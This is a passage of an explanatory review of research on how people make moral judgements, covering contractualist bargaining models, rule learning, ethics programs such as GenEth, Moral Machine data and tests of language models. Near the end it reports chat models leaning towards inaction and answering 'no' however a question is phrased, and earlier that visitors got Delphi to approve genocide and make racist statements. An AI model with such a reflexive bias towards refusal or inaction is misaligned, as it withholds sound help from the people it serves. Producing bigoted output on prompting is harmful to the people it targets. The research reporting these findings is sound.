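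People can save effort by imagining a negotiation instead of holding it, and by settling on general terms instead of starting afresh each time. In virtual bargaining they imagine negotiating a single case, and in universalization they imagine negotiating a general rule. Once people have a rule, they can apply it without thinking about agreement at all. For example, the rule against altering a neighbour's house works well because the neighbour would nearly always refuse. It fails only in the rare case where the neighbour would agree, such as when someone offers a million dollars for the change.

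Other psychologists have also described rules as shortcuts, but to the greatest total benefit rather than to what people would agree to. Levine and colleagues illustrate the difference by imagining ten tokens to be divided between two people. Each token is worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the highest total, $20, but the first would never agree to that. The mathematician John Nash's standard theory of bargaining predicts that they will choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. If the first person gets k tokens, the product is k × 2(10 − k), which is highest when k is 5. The first person then gets $5 and the second gets $10, for a total of $15.

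The theory predicts that people will stop relying on a rule and think harder when a case is unusual, since the rule was not made for it, and when the stakes are high, since a mistake would have serious consequences. They may also do so when they suspect that they would gain from reconsidering the rule. Levine and colleagues cite the COVID-19 pandemic as an example, when sweeping rules such as complete isolation gave way to exceptions for small groups of friends or a sip of water on a plane.

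Trujillo and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction about stakes with a probabilistic model based on the story of the stranger's offer. In the model, as Le Pargneux describes it, people use the low-effort rule when little is at stake and bargain in their heads when a lot is. The researchers varied the stakes and compared versions of the model with and without this switch. The version with the switch explained the answers better. However, only about a third of participants switched between the two methods, even though switching is the theory's most distinctive prediction. Another third always bargained and the rest always followed the rule.

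Trolley cases are a harder test, and the theory does not easily explain them. Lives are at stake, so it predicts that people will think about what everyone would accept. The man in Footbridge would presumably refuse to be pushed, which fits the usual verdict that pushing him is wrong. But the man on the side track in Switch would also refuse, and most people still allow the trolley to be turned. Suppose instead that the six people had to agree before they knew who would be the one and who would be among the five. They should all accept turning the trolley, because it would raise each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six. But they should accept pushing the man for the same reason, and most people reject that.

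A contractualist could reply that people agree on general rules, and that nobody would want to live under a rule that let strangers push them off bridges. That might explain why people react so strongly to Footbridge. It is much less clear why people bargaining over rules would care about the object behind the man in Man-in-Front.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why people condemn acts that seem to harm nobody, such as the siblings' incest in the studies of moral dumbfounding. They say it also has trouble explaining why people object to exploitation. A worker with no alternative might agree to terrible conditions for very low pay. Both sides would be better off than without the deal, but many people think the arrangement is wrong.

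Some of the same researchers have since proposed applying the theory to AI alignment, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025).

### Objections from 2026

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the theory in June 2026 with 27 commentaries. In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that the commentaries clarify the theory's limitations, and they revise the theory in response.

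Lieder, Cheung and Maier object in *What is Morality for?* that rules could equally be shortcuts to a moral aim other than agreement. They suggest global consequentialism, which judges rules and motives as well as acts by their results, or a compromise among several moral aims. Under global consequentialism, people would drop a rule when the stakes are high because following it would do too much damage. The theory's predictions about stakes and unusual cases would stay the same.

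The payments to Steve seem to support the agreement theory, since a million dollars would do more good at a charity. But a consequentialist could reply that a firm habit of compensating victims has good results in the long run, even if it sometimes misses a chance to do more good. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would need cases where the most beneficial general habit leads to a different judgement from the most acceptable deal. The experiments on bargaining power come close, since it is hard to see what good it does to favour whoever can more easily walk away from a deal.

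In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that the theory leaves out more of ordinary morality than Levine and colleagues admit. A dog cannot negotiate, and people born 200 years from now have nothing to offer us, yet most of us think it wrong to torment the dog or to leave those people a ruined planet. Imagining what the dog would say if it could bargain does not explain our concern for it, because that concern is why we include it in the bargain. Lloyd also thinks that theories based on rules or consequences can explain more than Levine and colleagues allow.

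The theory also puts the methods of judgement in order, from easily applied rules up to demanding negotiation, with mental effort determining how far up people go. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) questions this ordering. It argues that limited capacity for thought cannot be the only thing that determines which method people use, because they prefer some kinds of judgement to others and judgements based on stored rules continue to influence them. The experiments on property give this objection some support, since a large share of participants kept to the rule even though they had plenty of time, the case was bizarre and up to a million dollars was on offer.

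Another criticism is that nobody has said exactly how the mind represents a contract. A computer program that listed every term precisely would fail as a list of rules does, because it could not handle situations its author had not foreseen. Real agreements often leave terms vague on purpose. The US Constitution, for example, forbids "unreasonable" searches without defining the word. One suggestion is to represent contracts as probabilistic programs, which can include conditions such as "if I am confident that this is what you want" and estimate how likely they are to be met. Researchers could then calculate how much effort it takes to store a growing list of exceptions, and predict when people will replace the list with a new general rule.

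## Can rules be learned from examples of human verdicts?

In most of the models described so far, a researcher thought of a rule and then checked whether it matched people's verdicts. A learning model instead starts from the verdicts and searches for a rule, or a set of weights, that would produce them. Researchers have built such models to explain how people learn moral rules, to turn ethicists' advice into programs, and to predict what large numbers of people will choose.

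| Purpose | What goes in | What comes out | Can a person read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how people learn | A few labelled violations or observed choices | A rule, or weights on relationships | Yes |
| Follow ethicists' advice | Verdicts on a handful of scored cases | A rule made of minimum scores | Yes |
| Predict mass choices | Millions of choices from an online game | Weights, or a trained network | The weights, but not the network |

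### Why a learner might prefer a narrow rule

Suppose a father tells his daughter off three times for breaking her brother's toys. She could conclude that she must not break the toys, or that she must also not let them get broken. Both rules fit all three occasions. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that she has good reason to prefer the narrow rule because of the size principle, a statistical idea that also helps to explain how children learn words.

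According to the size principle, when every example fits both a narrow rule and a broad one, each new example makes the narrow rule more likely. If a rule covers a certain number of kinds of case, and each kind is equally likely to come up, the probability of seeing a particular series of n examples is

P(examples | rule) = (1/size)ⁿ

If the narrow rule covers four ways of breaking a toy and the broad rule adds four ways of letting one get broken, the probability of the three examples is (1/4)³, or 1/64, under the narrow rule and (1/8)³, or 1/512, under the broad one. The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1. Ten such examples would favour it by 1,024 to 1.

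*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) explains the idea with dice. A friend has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times. Every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but the results are about 460 times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

The calculation assumes that the examples come from the full range of things the rule forbids. If the father comments only on what his daughter does, and she rarely has the chance to save a toy from breaking, she can't learn anything from his silence about omissions. The three examples would then be equally likely under both rules.

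Judgment Misguided's *Learning social rules* (2016) describes how Nichols and colleagues tested the idea. Participants read examples of rule violations in which someone's action caused a certain outcome, then judged new examples. They extended the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but not to cases where someone failed to prevent an outcome.

In these experiments, a single example was enough. The size principle alone does not explain this, because one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1 when that rule is half the size of the broad one. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people have noticed that most rules forbid acts and so expect the next rule to do the same. This expectation could also be innate, and it is hard to tell whether it is learned or innate by studying adults, because they have already learned many rules.

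Nichols later extended the approach to other moral distinctions in a book, *Rational rules*, including the one behind the doctrine of double effect. As May explains, the harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee. Someone who makes a classmate cry to create a diversion intends the harm, while someone who sets off a fire alarm knowing that the noise will make the classmate cry only foresees it. If a child hears adults condemn only intended harms, the size principle favours a rule against intended harm. The child could then acquire something close to the means principle without anyone stating it, and without the innate moral grammar that Mikhail proposes. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, likewise argues that people can acquire such principles through general-purpose learning.

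Children probably don't hear only such examples. For the distinction between doing and allowing, Nichols can cite recorded conversations in which adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. But May points out that people often wrong each other through omissions and side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. This is a serious difficulty because a single example outside the narrow rule eliminates it, however many earlier examples fit. A child whose parents scold her for carelessly waking the baby cannot conclude that only intended harm is wrong. She would have to learn separate rules for different kinds of harm, and the size principle does not specify where one kind ends and another begins.

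### Hibbles and Glerks

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people respond to how widely a rule applies. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, in most versions divided into two groups called Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video that identified four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. They decided whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

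If the rule applied to everyone, it would be a striking coincidence for all four rule-breakers to come from a small group. The table compares people's answers with those of an unbiased learner that initially treats a rule for one group and a rule for everyone as equally likely.

| Rule-breakers' group as a share of the island | Odds favouring a rule for that group only | Unbiased learner applies rule to other group | Adults | Children |
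|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults applied the rule to the other group less often when the rule-breakers came from a small group, as the size principle predicts, but they always applied it more widely than the unbiased learner did. Among the 120 children, aged five to eight, the older ones resembled the adults. The five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, whatever the size of the group.

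Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a bias towards inclusive rules. Learners need some such bias, because the narrowest rule that fits the father's three tellings-off forbids only those three acts, and a learner guided by size alone would choose it. But one shared bias does not explain the adults' answers. If they all had the same bias and answered in proportion to their confidence, that bias would have to favour inclusive rules by about 240 to 1 in the first row and only about 2 to 1 in the last. Either people's starting expectations differ a great deal, or people pay less attention to group size than the model does.

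The researchers also gave the model only two candidate rules. A child at home has to work out for herself that intention, group membership or the time of day might matter. And ribbons are morally neutral, so the experiment shows that people can learn the scope of an arbitrary rule this way, but not that they learned their moral rules this way.

### Learning whose interests count

A child also has to learn how much different people's interests count. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model how she might work this out by watching what others do. They assume that people give weight to themselves, their relatives, their own group, everyone, particular people they exchange favours with, and members of a wider cooperative community. The weight someone gives another person is the sum of the weights for every relationship between them.

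For example, suppose Anna gives a weight of 0.5 to relatives and 0.1 to everyone, and nothing else applies. Her sister then counts for 0.6 and a stranger for 0.1. If Anna has to choose between a benefit of 3 for her sister and a benefit of 10 for the stranger, helping her sister is worth 1.8 to her and helping the stranger 1.0, so she will probably help her sister. An observer who sees her do so can infer that her sister counts for more than three times as much as a stranger. If he attributes this to kinship, he can also predict how Anna will treat a brother he has never met.

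The observer uses Bayes' rule to estimate everyone's weights together. He assumes members of a group tend to have similar weights, so he also learns something about Anna's neighbours from her choices. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated this with 20 artificial people in two groups and a learner who saw up to 2,000 choices, mostly by her relatives and her own group. The learner quickly worked out their weights but remained unsure about the other group's. She was also slow to spot which pairs of people were exchanging favours.

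Learners who know other people's weights must still set their own. In the model, they move towards the weights of the people they value, as a child might copy a parent. Copying alone would average out a society's values, so it cannot explain where new moral ideas come from. Learners therefore also adjust their weights to fit their own attachments. Someone who becomes fond of one member of a group she had ignored may start to give weight to the whole group. May describes a similar process in the rapid change in American attitudes to gay people, as people who disapproved of homosexuality found out that some of their children, friends and co-workers were gay. He adds that this looks very different from the statistical learning of rules.

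People might instead learn from how their choices turn out. Spiteri, Maier and Lieder (2026) propose in *A computational theory of learning moral weights* that someone gives another person's welfare more weight when considering it leads to better results than expected, and less when it leads to worse ones. They simulate this learning in markets, which reward cooperation with strangers, and in settings without markets, which reward exploitation. Their theory and the 2017 model should make different predictions about a child whose parents are generous to strangers in a town where strangers cheat. Under the 2017 model, copying her parents would raise the weight she gives strangers, whereas under the 2026 theory her own experience would lower it.

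Simulations can show that such learning is possible, but not that people do it. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2026) provides some experimental evidence that people learn from the outcomes of their moral decisions. Participants made 13 moral decisions and saw the consequences. For some, following moral rules led to better outcomes, while for others weighing costs and benefits did. Without realising it, participants relied increasingly on whichever approach had worked, and the change carried over to a separate questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes. Researchers who tell people what happened after each choice may therefore alter the rule they are trying to find.

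### Rules from ethicists' verdicts

The philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that any of them can give way to a stronger one. He offered no method beyond intuition for deciding which is stronger in a particular case. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) tried to extract such a method from intuitions.

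The program MedEthEx advises on dilemmas in which a patient has refused a recommended treatment and a health-care worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. It scores each option from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy.

In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic for long-standing religious reasons and will probably die without it. Accepting the refusal scores −2 on avoiding harm, because the worker could have prevented a severe harm, but +2 on autonomy, because the decision is fully the patient's own. Trying again to change the patient's mind scores −1 on autonomy. The ethicists judged that the worker should accept the refusal.

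This kind of dilemma allows 18 possible cases. MedEthEx learned its rule from four of them. The correct answers came from the work of two philosophers, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a logical rule covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Reversing the two options in a positive example gives a negative one, because if accepting is better than trying again in a case, then trying again is not better than accepting.

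In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) extended the method to other subjects and set out the learning step by step. One of their examples is a car that can take over from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object in the road. In the second, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane for no apparent reason. The ethicist says the car should leave the first driver alone and take control from the second.

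| | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Object ahead: leave driver alone | −1 | 1 |
| Object ahead: take control | −1 | −1 |
| **Better option minus worse** | **0** | **2** |
| Drifting: take control | 1 | −1 |
| Drifting: leave driver alone | −1 | 1 |
| **Better option minus worse** | **2** | **−2** |

The program uses only the differences:

1. It starts with a rule so general that each option counts as better than the other.
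2. The object case shows that an option scoring 2 lower on autonomy can be the worse one. The program makes the rule more specific by requiring the better option to score no more than 1 lower on autonomy.
3. The drifting case conflicts with this rule, which rejects the correct option and accepts the wrong one. To exclude the wrong option, the program also requires the better option to score no more than 1 lower on staying in lane.
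4. The rule still rejects the correct option in the drifting case. The program makes the rule more general by adding an alternative, which is that the better option scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane.

An option is now better if it scores no more than 1 lower on either duty, or if it scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane. After six cases, the rule covers five duties and has five alternatives. An option is better if it does any of the following:

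- scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane
- scores at least 1 higher on preventing a collision
- scores at least 1 higher on preventing imminent harm to people
- scores at least 1 higher on keeping to the speed limit, and no more than 1 lower on preventing harm
- scores no more than 1 lower on staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm

Anyone can read this rule, and so can find its mistakes. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car would steer back towards the pedestrian if it took over. Taking control would better fulfil the duty to stay in lane, so the rule's first alternative favours taking control. Leaving the driver alone would better fulfil the duty to prevent harm, so the third alternative favours leaving the driver alone. Under the rule, each option is therefore better than the other. The rule is guaranteed to be consistent only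 on its six training cases, and these two duties don't conflict in any of them. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases do not cover every interaction. Adding the pedestrian case to the training set would force the program to correct the rule.

If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, no correction to the rule can fit both. The program then prompts the ethicist for a new duty or a finer scale that separates them. This is a sensible way to discover what matters, but it also lets the ethicist always make the rule fit by describing the cases differently. As with the programs for double effect, people do much of the moral reasoning beforehand, here by choosing the duties and the scores.

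Anderson and Anderson tested the program on 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, medication reminders and refusals of treatment. Five ethicists answered the questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the program's. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the program.

About 60 per cent of the questions were training cases, on which the program was bound to give the same answers as the ethicist who trained it. That ethicist was also one of the five and agreed with the program every time. Among the other four, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. In the driving section, only two of the eight questions were new.

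Even a perfect score would not show that the program had found the rule ordinary people use. The method, which Anderson and colleagues describe as a version of Rawls's reflective equilibrium, produces a rule that certain ethicists endorse in cases chosen because ethicists agree about them. The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about refusals of treatment, the subject where Anderson and Anderson think a machine is least likely to be used.

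### Forty million choices

Other researchers have used far more examples from people with no special expertise. The Moral Machine, the website behind the 42-country trolley study, mainly asked visitors whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups were random combinations of 20 characters, including a girl, an old man, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog. Some were passengers and others were pedestrians, who might be crossing legally or illegally. The site collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries.

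Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, modelled these choices with weights on abstract features. Instead of giving each character a separate weight, they broke the characters down into 18 features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor". If U is the total weight of those who live when the car swerves minus the total for those who live when it stays on course, then

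P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵁ)

Suppose someone gives "young" a weight of 1 and "old" a weight of −0.5, and swerving would save a girl and kill an old woman. Features the two share, such as "female", cancel out. U is 1.5, so the probability that this person chooses to swerve is 0.82.

Kim and colleagues' model, like the 2017 model of moral learning, gives each person individual weights that tend to resemble those of their group. The researchers drew on 10,000 visitors who had each judged 13 scenarios. They trained the model on the first eight choices of up to 128 people at a time and used it to predict each person's other five. Its predictions became more accurate as they added people, because data from some people helped predict the choices of others. A version that treated each person separately did not improve with more people. Models that gave everyone the same weights did, but they were less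 accurate than the full model.

They also found that people took longer over scenarios where the model's predicted probability of swerving was near one half. This suggests that the weights capture something about how hard a choice feels. It does not show that people add up weights in their heads, since any model that identified the close decisions would probably predict the same delays.

### Using a network to find missing factors

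Kim and colleagues chose the 18 features in advance, so their model could not show whether any other feature mattered. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*) used a neural network to look for missing factors in about 12.5 million Moral Machine choices between two groups of pedestrians. A neural network is a program that finds its own combinations of the inputs by adjusting thousands of numbers.

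The readable model gave each character a weight, and took points away from a group if the car had to swerve to save it or if its members were crossing illegally. It predicted 76.3 per cent of choices in dilemmas kept back for testing, against 77.4 per cent for the network. The overall difference was small, but the readable model was badly wrong in some dilemmas.

| Dilemma | People who saved the first | Readable model | Network |
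|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman crossing illegally, or cat crossing legally | 78% | 41% | 80% |
| Man, or boy | 11% | 42% | 10% |
| Old woman, or younger woman | 26% | 48% | 27% |

In the first dilemma, the pregnant woman loses points because she is crossing illegally and because the car has to swerve to save her. Together these penalties outweigh the difference in value between her and the cat. People evidently do not add things up this way when choosing between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a bonus for the human side in such dilemmas, and another for the young when the two sides differ only in age.

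These are two of six contrasts that the designers of the Moral Machine built into the scenarios without telling the players. The others are more people against fewer, male against female, fit against fat, and high status against low. Adding all six raised the readable model's accuracy to 77.1 per cent. The method found real contrasts, which is encouraging, but the designers already knew about them.

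The same researchers developed the method further in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019). Scientific regret minimisation means improving a model by looking at the errors it could have avoided. Normally, a researcher looks for the cases where a model is furthest from the data. But if the data contain random noise, then on average

squared error against the data = squared error against the truth + variance of the noise

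In a large dataset, the biggest errors may therefore be mostly noise. A network trained on millions of choices smooths out much of that noise, so Agrawal and colleagues compared the readable model with the network's predictions rather than with the choices themselves.

One dilemma shows why it helps to compare the readable model with the network. A car is heading for four humans, and swerving would kill a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4 per cent of 649 people chose to kill the humans. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 per cent did so. The readable model predicted 12 per cent and the network 17 per cent. Because these predictions were close, the comparison correctly gave no reason to change the readable model. Agrawal and colleagues call the result noise, but a fault in the recorded data seems more likely, because chance could hardly produce such a figure among 649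 people.

The researchers went through four rounds of comparison on about 15.2 million choices, adding more factors each time.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Character weights only | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two factors | 76.4% |
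| With combinations of three factors | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

The final readable model is as accurate as the network, although most of its accuracy comes from the character weights and the two original penalties. The last row shows the upper limit on accuracy for any model that makes the same prediction for everyone. This limit is slightly too high because the researchers calculated it from the same choices being predicted. A model with individual weights, such as Kim and colleagues' model, could in principle exceed the limit if people who differ from the majority do so consistently.

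The more interesting result is a set of three patterns that Agrawal and colleagues found along the way:

- **Criminals against animals.** People strongly prefer saving humans to saving animals, but much less so when the human is a criminal.
- **Children who break the law.** People treat illegal crossing less harshly when only children are doing it than when an adult is with them.
- **Missing signals.** When there is no crossing signal and the car is heading for a woman or an athlete, people's choices fall halfway between those for legal and illegal crossing. When it is heading for a man or a large person, they choose almost as if he or she were crossing illegally.

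A search through millions of choices will turn up some patterns by chance, so the researchers ran three new experiments with about 2,000 people and registered their predictions in advance. In all 18 comparisons, people saved criminals over dogs less often than they saved other humans over dogs, by between 11 and 28 per cent. For children, three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none. All eight predictions about missing signals were correct.

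These patterns are good candidates for unstated rules, since few players would probably say that a large man deserves less benefit of the doubt than an athlete. But the experiments recorded only choices, so nobody knows whether the players could have explained them. The explanations come from the researchers, who suggest that people excuse children for not knowing they are doing wrong, as the law often does. Finding factors also took a good deal of human judgement. Agrawal and colleagues used the network to find dilemmas that the readable model got wrong, but they had to decide for themselves what those dilemmas had in common. Comparing the two models also could not reveal a factor that both had missed.

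The network also receives only 42 numbers, which list the characters, the car's position and the signal, so unlike a model trained on text, it does not have to work out what is happening in a story. The players chose to visit the site, and all played the same game, in which it is certain who will die and strangers are labelled as doctors or criminals. They had to pick one of two outcomes, so the data do not record when they thought both were permissible.

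The design of the dilemmas is the main limitation for studying the doctrine of double effect. The car kills whoever is in its way, and nobody's body is needed to stop it, so even forty million of these choices contain no evidence about whether people object to using someone as a means. The penalty for swerving may still reflect the action principle.

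## Do language models reproduce the rules people use?

A language model receives a moral dilemma as a written story, whereas the network trained on the Moral Machine's choices received each one as a list of numbers. Language models are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers usually train them further to answer questions and follow instructions, so anyone can give one the story of Footbridge and ask whether the push is permissible.

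If a language model gives the same answer as most people to a trolley case, that is weak evidence that it uses the same rules, because many of the texts models are trained on discuss these cases and report how people judge them. Its answers could also match people's for quite different reasons. A model might match people in three ways, and each needs its own evidence.

| What matches | Example | Evidence needed |
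|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | The model allows Switch and forbids Footbridge | Agreement with people on unfamiliar cases |
| Features | The model approves less when the man's body has to stop the trolley, and the drop is about as large as it is for people | Minimal pairs that people and the model both judge |
| Process | The model classifies the harm as a means on the way to its verdict | Experiments that change the model's internal activity |

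A model that forbade every act described as a push would match people's verdicts on Switch and Footbridge but miss the difference between Loop and Man-in-Front.

### Delphi

The best-known attempt to teach a language model ordinary morality is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. A user types in a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returns a short verdict, such as "it's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe how they built it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They started with a model that had already learned to answer common-sense questions, because a moral judgement often depends on knowing how the world works. A person has to know what electricity does, for example, to see what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin. They then trained the model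 on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations.

On cases it had not been trained on, Delphi's answers were correct 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task. But the test was fairly lenient. For 1,000 situations, three crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) said whether Delphi's answer was plausible, and people can find an answer plausible that they would not have given themselves. Many of the situations were probably also easy, since Delphi reached 86.9 per cent accuracy after training on only a thousandth of the examples.

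Some of Delphi's answers suggest that it responds to morally relevant features. It returned "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding such details to simple acts. Delphi's answers always moved in the same direction as people's, but agreement fell to 74.5 per cent when the size of the change also had to match.

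The public soon found that Delphi gave some verdicts few people would give. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and objected only at $15 billion. Visitors also got it to make racist and sexist statements and approve of genocide, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

Jiang and colleagues measured some of these failures themselves by combining 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3 per cent of them, most often those about people with low social status. For statements that people *should* have these rights, the figure fell to 0.2 per cent. The first wording may have partly tested knowledge of facts, since someone could deny that North Koreans have a certain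 right while insisting that they should. Delphi also returned "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where many people consider it unclean.

### Can crowd labels teach morality?

The most detailed critique of Delphi first appeared in November 2021 as *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a response by Talat, Blix and colleagues to the original Delphi paper. They broadened the argument in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). Their objections concern both what Delphi learned and whether anyone should build such a system.

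Many of the situations in the training data came from Reddit, particularly a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Crowdworkers supplied the labels, and most of those whose background is known were white Americans. Talat and colleagues add that many of the labels are not moral judgements. Delphi returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise rather than immoral.

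Jiang and colleagues deliberately included social conventions, citing psychologists who deny a clear line between moral and conventional norms. That is a reasonable defence for including table manners, but an allergy is neither a moral nor a conventional matter. If the labels mix morality with medical advice, a researcher can't assume that a pattern the network has found is a moral rule.

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's moral judgements. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can come close to the truth because the ox has a weight that someone can check. They think moral questions have no comparable answer, and that majorities have often been wrong, as when they accepted slavery. This objection is weaker against a model that only describes people's judgements, but giving one verdict per situation still leaves out disagreement, such as the near-even split over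 Loop.

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of people's moral judgements. They say that they do not necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. Talat and colleagues reply that a machine that returns "it's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its builders intend, and that nobody can debate with it or hold it to account. Delphi's website gave only bare verdicts. Reporting each answer as an estimate, for example that 80 per cent of a certain group would disapprove, would meet part of this objection.

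In the journal version of the Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues trace their method to Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect people's judgements of many cases and look for the principles behind them. Their work covers only the first half of this procedure, because Delphi's 11 billion parameters produce verdicts without a stated principle. It is also not obvious that crowdworkers' quick labels count as considered judgements.

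In *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir looked for the missing principles by giving Delphi standard questionnaires about morality. They found some inconsistencies, but Delphi's answers tended to reflect the moral outlook of the groups that had labelled its training data. However, a questionnaire about broad values is too coarse to show whether Delphi follows something like the means principle.

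### Changing one feature at a time

Stories from psychology experiments suit that purpose better because the researchers vary features deliberately. In 2023 Allen Nie and colleagues assembled MoCa, a collection of stories from 24 cognitive science papers, and labelled each story with the features the original researchers had studied. They then compared language models' answers with those of the original participants. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but the features that most affected the models' answers were not the ones that mattered most to people.

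A year earlier, Zhijing Jin and colleagues had tested models on stories about jumping a queue, interfering with someone's property and breaking a made-up rule about a swimming pool. The models often failed to recognise when breaking a rule was acceptable. They did better when the researchers led them through questions about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose from breaking it. This doesn't show that the models would have considered those questions unprompted.

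Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, kept the control of a psychology experiment but used more stories. They drew diagrams of cause and effect and had GPT-4 fill in the details. Each story came in eight versions, which varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acted or let someone else act.

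In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park. The renovation would improve the facilities but temporarily close a well-loved space. In some versions, the city would have closed the space anyway. In others, a colleague plans the renovation and Noor does not prevent it.

A hundred people rated 10 of these stories, all involving mild harms, for whether the act was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. The table gives the average differences on the rating scales, with 95 per cent intervals.

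| Comparison | Difference in permissibility | Difference in intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus unavoidable harm | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Act minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

People judged harm as a means slightly less permissible and more intended than harm as a side effect, which agrees with the earlier trolley experiments. Whether the harm was avoidable affected their judgements more. Fränken and colleagues report no clear effect of acting rather than omitting to act, but the interval for permissibility excludes zero, and people judged acting more permissible, contrary to the action principle. Noor's omission is failing to stop a colleague, which people may judge differently from letting a trolley run on.

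GPT-4 and Claude 2, the two models tested, showed the same pattern for means and for avoidable harm. Their answers about intention were less informative because they were often neutral or the lowest possible rating. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The stories have a weakness that would also affect tests of newer models. The means version of Noor's story contains the words "as a means to", so a model could respond to the phrase without working out what caused what. The experiment also changes what "means" involves, because closing a park inconveniences people but does not use anybody's body to achieve a goal. A ban on using people might not apply to it.

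### Newer comparisons with people

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) gave 22 dilemmas to several chat models and 285 Americans. Where a rule conflicted with the greater good, the models favoured doing nothing even more strongly than people did. The models' answers therefore fit an exaggerated version of the action principle.

Further studies with 474 and 491 people found that most models also leaned towards answering "no", however the question was phrased. For example, a model might answer "no" when asked whether to report a friend's crime, and "no" again when asked whether to keep quiet about it. These answers give opposite advice, so the model's verdict depends on the phrasing as well as the story, and no moral rule about reporting crimes could explain both. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the extra training that turns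 them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes both biases.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to remove such effects by averaging. They asked each of 22 models about every story 60 times, using three forms of question and both orders of the possible answers. In one story, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Other versions stress the lives saved, describe the hostages' terror, or make the hostages the agent's family.

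In the original stories, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. This may partly reflect the bias towards inaction, because refusing to kill the leader also means doing nothing. The added details made nearly all the models more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed the rule strictly at first shifted about as much as the others.

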